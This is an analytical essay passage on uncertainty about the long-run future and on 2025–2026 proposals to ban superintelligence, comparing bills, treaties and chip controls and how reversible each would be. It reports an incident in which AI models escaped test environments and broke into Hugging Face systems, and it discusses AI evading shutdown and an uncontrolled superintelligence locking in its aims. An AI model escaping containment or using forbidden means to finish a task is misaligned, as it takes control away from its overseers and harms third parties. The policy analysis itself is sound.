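A more radical objection is that nobody can tell what would preserve good options over the very long run. DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) restates an argument from his 2025 series of essays. The argument starts from unawareness, which means that people have not thought of some possibilities and can picture others only vaguely.

DiGiovanni argues that people don't know enough to assume that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out. People sometimes discover a consideration that reverses their view of whether an action is good, and they have no sound way to estimate how many more they have missed or whether those would favor the action. He thinks that if people care about everyone affected over the whole future, their estimates should be so imprecise that they can't say which of two strategies is better.

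This raises two doubts about the long reflection. More options might not lead to better futures, and an act meant to keep options open might close them. For example, a treaty that delayed space settlement might leave space to a country that never signed, or require inspections that a later ruler could use to control everyone. It may also have effects that no one has thought of. Making future generations wiser or richer doesn't avoid the problem, because it is just as unclear whether giving them more power would be good in the long run.

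Several replies try to limit the force of DiGiovanni's argument. *A case for ignoring unawareness* argues that people can have reasons to prefer an action even when its expected value is not clearly higher, and that they can set unawareness aside by favouring simple, robust arguments. Most people decide this way, but it works only if the complicated effects are small or roughly balanced, which DiGiovanni disputes. *The Train to Arbitraryland* asks where the line falls between understanding a problem well enough to trust a best guess and having to suspend judgement. The question is fair, but an unclear line doesn't show that we understand the very long-run future well enough to trust a best guess about it.

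One could also reply that people might have reason to leave a choice to wiser successors without knowing which considerations will settle it, just as a patient can sensibly rely on a good doctor without knowing what the diagnosis will be. But a patient has evidence that the doctor is competent and wants to help. Nobody has comparable evidence about who will be in charge in 10,000 years, so this reply raises the problem of bad choosers again.

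Unawareness doesn't support a forestaller's case either. If people can't tell whether delaying space settlement is good in the very long run, they can't tell whether destroying the capacity for it is good. They can only assess effects on a scale they can check. They can judge a one-month pause, or a treaty that expires after 20 years, at least partly by what happens before it ends, but the case for a reflection of 10,000 years depends almost entirely on what happens afterwards.

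## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, several people and groups have proposed banning superintelligence by law or treaty. A legislature or a group of states could debate a ban, vote on it and later repeal it, whereas a company that disabled every rival AI project would impose its decision by force. Whether anyone would ever lift a ban depends on details that some of the proposals leave out.

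### What each proposal would ban

In October 2025 a group of AI scientists, Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. As the Labour peer Lord Hunt summarises it in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, their condition for lifting the ban is that scientists agree the work can proceed safely and controllably and that the public strongly supports it. No other proposal has such a clear condition, but the signatories did not name anyone to judge whether it was met.

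The next month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, the computations that produce an AI model. The coalition would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the limits harder to check. Members would track AI chips and verify how their owners used them. The restrictions would last until AI development could go ahead without the dangers the researchers fear, such as extinction.

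Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, would enforce limits on AI mainly through chips. Aguirre (2025) argues in *How to not build AGI* that software is easy to copy and move across borders, while advanced chips are scarce, expensive and easy to count. Manufacturers could design a chip to work only in an approved place, or to stop after a certain amount of computing unless someone renewed its licence. He would prohibit a runaway to superintelligence but only manage other powerful AI. Whoever issued the licences would control whether the chips kept working. If that body collapsed, the chips would stop even though nobody had decided to continue the ban.

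On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the UK Parliament drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly developed one could go to prison for life. The same maximum sentence would apply to work on AI that can carry out AI research largely by itself. Developers would have to take precautions against making their systems better at hacking or manipulating people. Companies that supply computing power would have to report who uses it, but the draft does not limit how much they can supply.

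The Home Secretary would enforce these rules, and could order a company that had broken none of them to stop work for up to six months at a time. Each renewal would require a statement to Parliament. But the ban itself has no expiry date and no condition that would lift it, so only a new Act of Parliament could end it. Even solving alignment would not make a superintelligence legal, because the definition depends on a system's capabilities, whatever its goals.

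A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would combine a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause. Their first summary covered any AI that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI and perhaps some existing systems (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). When they introduced the bill three weeks later, they had narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds people in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). The bill would also prohibit systems that show certain warning signs, such as evading shutdown or improving themselves (HK01, *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*).

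The pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train or modify them until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. This condition for lifting the pause is weak because it depends on administrative work, not on whether AI has become safe. A president could end the pause quickly by appointing officials who would write lax rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

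Governments could also get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, as the AI researcher David Krueger proposes in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips. It uses machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, with lenses from Zeiss in Germany. Governments would compensate the companies, buy back chips from their owners and check one another's compliance. Krueger gives no condition for rebuilding the industry. A much milder bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026).

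| Proposal | What it forbids | Capacity it restricts | Who enforces it | What would end it, and who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support; no judge named |
| Draft agreement, November 2025 | Large training runs and dangerous research | Chips, training and research | Member states, led by the US and China | An end to the main dangers; presumably the members judge |
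| Aguirre | A runaway to superintelligence | Chips, through built-in controls | Governments, under international agreements | Whoever licenses the chips could allow more computing |
| ControlAI's UK draft | Developing or operating superintelligence | Some research and training; suppliers only report on chips | The Home Secretary | No condition; Parliament could repeal it |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI temporarily | Training and modifying advanced AI | A Department of AI | Ban: no condition. Pause: the department has staff and rules |
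| Krueger | Making and keeping advanced AI chips | Chips and factories | Governments, which check one another | No condition |

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of these proposals was in force by early December 2026. Sobel's is a private member's bill, which very rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government is considering narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). There is no sign that the bill has advanced since September.

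The American bill was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their chances have improved because Democrats won both houses that month, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

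Even so, a bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks some AI laws could get them. But President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. If every Democrat voted for the ban, it would still need 11 more votes in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

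Congress may prefer something weaker. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other bills as the serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator to evaluate advanced systems and let the government block dangerous ones, but none would ban superintelligence outright.

No government appears to have adopted the draft international agreement, Aguirre's scheme or Krueger's. Twenty-two countries declared in September that AI must stay under human control, but Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any international scheme to govern it. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) responded by asking countries to license AI companies, hold them liable for harm and stop AI from improving itself.

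### Could a ban become permanent?

Sanders and Casar want their ban on superintelligence to be permanent, but some of its supporters seem to want one that could eventually be lifted. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill, said a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future" (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). Hunt uses the same phrase. Someone who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous today may still want people to have it in a hundred years.

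Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as one of the four main kinds of existential catastrophe. Technological maturity is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that people could feasibly achieve. If superintelligence is possible, a world that never built it would fall short of that maturity. If people and weaker AI could eventually make nearly all the same discoveries, a ban would mostly delay them. The loss would be far greater if they could not, or if the ban spread to the rest of science.

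Even a temporary ban has drawbacks. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a ten-year ban would lead to 60 million preventable deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.75% chance of extinction would kill the same number of people on average, so the ban would be worthwhile if it reduced that chance by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence could prevent nine-tenths of all deaths, the ban would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 6.75 points.

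This counts only deaths during the ban and people alive today. Including later generations makes extinction look much worse, since none of them would exist, but it also makes an endless ban look worse. A short delay would lose very little in the long term by comparison. Ten years would shrink what humanity could ever reach by about two-billionths, based on Ord's figure for the expansion of the universe.

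The body that enforces a ban would have reasons to continue it. Officials would be blamed if they recommended lifting the ban and a disaster followed, but nobody could identify the patients who died because the ban delayed a treatment. The body would also employ many of the experts whose agreement counted towards the scientific consensus needed to lift the ban, and the ban would leave fewer jobs for them elsewhere. If consensus required 90% of these experts to agree, slightly more than 10% could keep the ban in place.

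The public might also be slow to agree. Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly.

AI companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and they and their investors would press hard to end a ban. Governments that feared falling behind would too. A national ban therefore seems more likely to end too early than to last forever. An international ban would be harder to end, especially if its members had agreed to punish any that left.

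### Lifting a ban and losing control

Supporters reply that a ban is reversible, unlike a loss of control over AI. Hunt cites a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that such a loss could be "catastrophic" and "irreversible".

Some losses of control are reversible. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their test environments and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). OpenAI moved to contain them once it found out. A loss of control becomes permanent only if the AI can prevent people from regaining it, and ControlAI defines superintelligence in very similar terms.

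An uncontrolled superintelligence would itself be a forestaller. It would cause lock-in if it could reach everything people might use to stop it, prevent them from rebuilding what it took, keep the same aims, and ensure that nobody else could reverse its decision. Supporters of a prohibition are therefore right that such an AI could cause lock-in, although this does not show how likely anyone is to build one.

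Their claim that people can lift a ban is true in law, but whether people could lift one in practice depends on the answers to the same four questions.

A national ban would not reach every source of the capacity to build superintelligence. The UK draft applies only to work carried out at least substantially in Britain, and as Aguirre points out, developers can usually get around a local prohibition by moving. An agreement about chips would reach much further because, as ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti explains in a 2026 article in Persuasion, the chip industry depends on a handful of companies in the United States and friendly countries, and satellites can spot the largest data centres. But the agreement would still not reach engineers or published research.

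How quickly developers could rebuild depends on what a government destroys. Under the two bills, most of the world's chips, engineers and research would remain, so companies could probably restart quickly after a repeal. Krueger's plan would be much harder to undo. He says that no individual at TSMC knows how to make the most advanced chips and that only the company as a team can. If the team broke up, its successors would have to relearn much of what it knew, as the successors to Iran's dead nuclear scientists might have to. Samsung and Intel are perhaps only a few years behind, so governments would have to dismantle their most advanced factories as well.

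A lasting ban would also have to become stricter. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a dangerous system every year. A system that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²² in ten years, so officials would have to police training runs a thousand times smaller. Miotti fears that monitoring could become impossible within a few years. Some proposals therefore restrict research too, but to enforce that, a government would need to watch many more people, and future governments would have to want the ban enough to accept this.

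Repealing a ban would be fairly easy in Britain, where a majority in Parliament is normally enough. It would be harder in the United States, where passing a ban and repealing it would each normally take 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators could keep a ban in place. A country that wanted to end a ban set by treaty might have to persuade many others. ControlAI's draft requires the government to seek a treaty that includes measures to induce other countries to join, and members could use similar pressure against a country that wanted to leave.

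A national ban is therefore likely only to delay superintelligence, possibly not for long. A well-enforced agreement on chips could delay it much longer, and Krueger's plan might do the same even after its supporters had lost interest. None of these would lock in the wider future by itself. Lock-in would become much more likely if the enforcers gained enough power to rule everyone else, or secretly kept superintelligence for themselves. The UK draft partly addresses the second danger, because its ban would also bind the Crown, and so the British government.

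### The opponents

Some opponents deny that the danger exists. A critic of Miotti, also writing in Persuasion, argues that intelligence is not a single measurable thing, that self-improvement will level off, and that machines will not develop goals of their own. The critic adds that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also help make a vaccine against it, so a ban could remove protection against this and other threats. The critic still wants independent experts to test and approve the most powerful systems.

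The objection about intelligence is a problem for the American bill, which compares AI with human cognitive performance. It is less of a problem for ControlAI's definition, because a court need not measure intelligence to decide whether a system could defeat the police, though this would be hard to prove in advance. Self-improvement may well level off, but the critic gives no reason to think this would happen before AI could overpower a government.

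The attack on Hugging Face also makes it harder to be confident that AI will do only what people intend. It is weaker evidence that AI invents its own goals, because the models seem to have been using forbidden means to complete a task they had been assigned.

Other opponents, The Standard reports, warn that slowing development in the United States could make the country less competitive. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. The worry about competition is a good objection to a ban in one country, but a weaker one to an international ban that rivals could verify, which is why the sponsors of both bills also want such a ban.

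People can also accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still fear those who would enforce a ban. Hanson's argument that a long reflection would require world government applies here too, if preventing superintelligence means monitoring everyone's research and computers for centuries. Even the British draft contains some worrying powers. Inspectors could test a company's AI without letting the company observe, and the Home Secretary could publish only general conclusions. The secrecy is there because a developer that knew the test could train its system to pass. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the Home Secretary had stopped a dangerous project or merely an unwelcome one.

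Krueger shares the fear of surveillance but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if governments wait until dangerous AI is cheap, they will be tempted to spy on everyone. Removing the chips now, he says, might only require them to watch former industry workers. Miotti also rejects a global regulator. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he proposes a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and deter everyone else from building it. That would divide power among the members, but countries outside the coalition would still have to obey a rule they had not chosen.

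### Keeping a ban reversible

Legislators could set a ban to expire unless they renewed it. In the US Senate, supporters would normally need 60 votes to renew it, whereas opponents would need 60 to repeal a permanent ban. An expiring ban would be less likely to outlast its support, but more likely to end because of a political quarrel. With an 80% chance of renewal every five years, it would have about a 41% chance of lasting 25 years. Developers could also stockpile chips before the ban expired and start racing as soon as it did.

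Regular reviews would be less risky. ControlAI's draft requires the Home Secretary to reassess the precautions for developers at least every six months and explain why they restrict no more than necessary, but not to consider whether the ban itself is still needed. Parliament could add that question and specify which results would lead to a vote on lifting the ban, something the World Health Assembly has never done for smallpox. Reviewing the ban would require experts who understand how to build the forbidden systems, and those experts could take their knowledge elsewhere. Companies would also have published criteria to lobby over.

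Governments could also preserve knowledge, but the British draft would require courts to order the destruction of illegal models, their code, research records and every backup, except anything investigators needed. If the ban turned out to be a mistake, researchers would have to repeat much of the work. Safety researchers would also lose evidence of how the systems behaved. A government could keep one sealed copy, but it would carry some of the same risks as the last stocks of smallpox virus. Anyone who stole it could skip most of the work that the ban was meant to prevent, and Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing models from American companies.

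Authority over the ban could also be divided. One body might enforce it while another decided when to lift it, so that the enforcers were not judging whether their own jobs should continue. States could also share control of Aguirre's chip licences. If any large training run needed approval from five of seven states, no government acting alone could build a superintelligence on those chips or keep the ban in place. But any three could block a run forever, even after the unlock condition had been met, and a state that expected to lose the vote might start making its own chips. An emergency stop would also have to require fewer approvals than a restart, because an AI might escape while the governments were voting.
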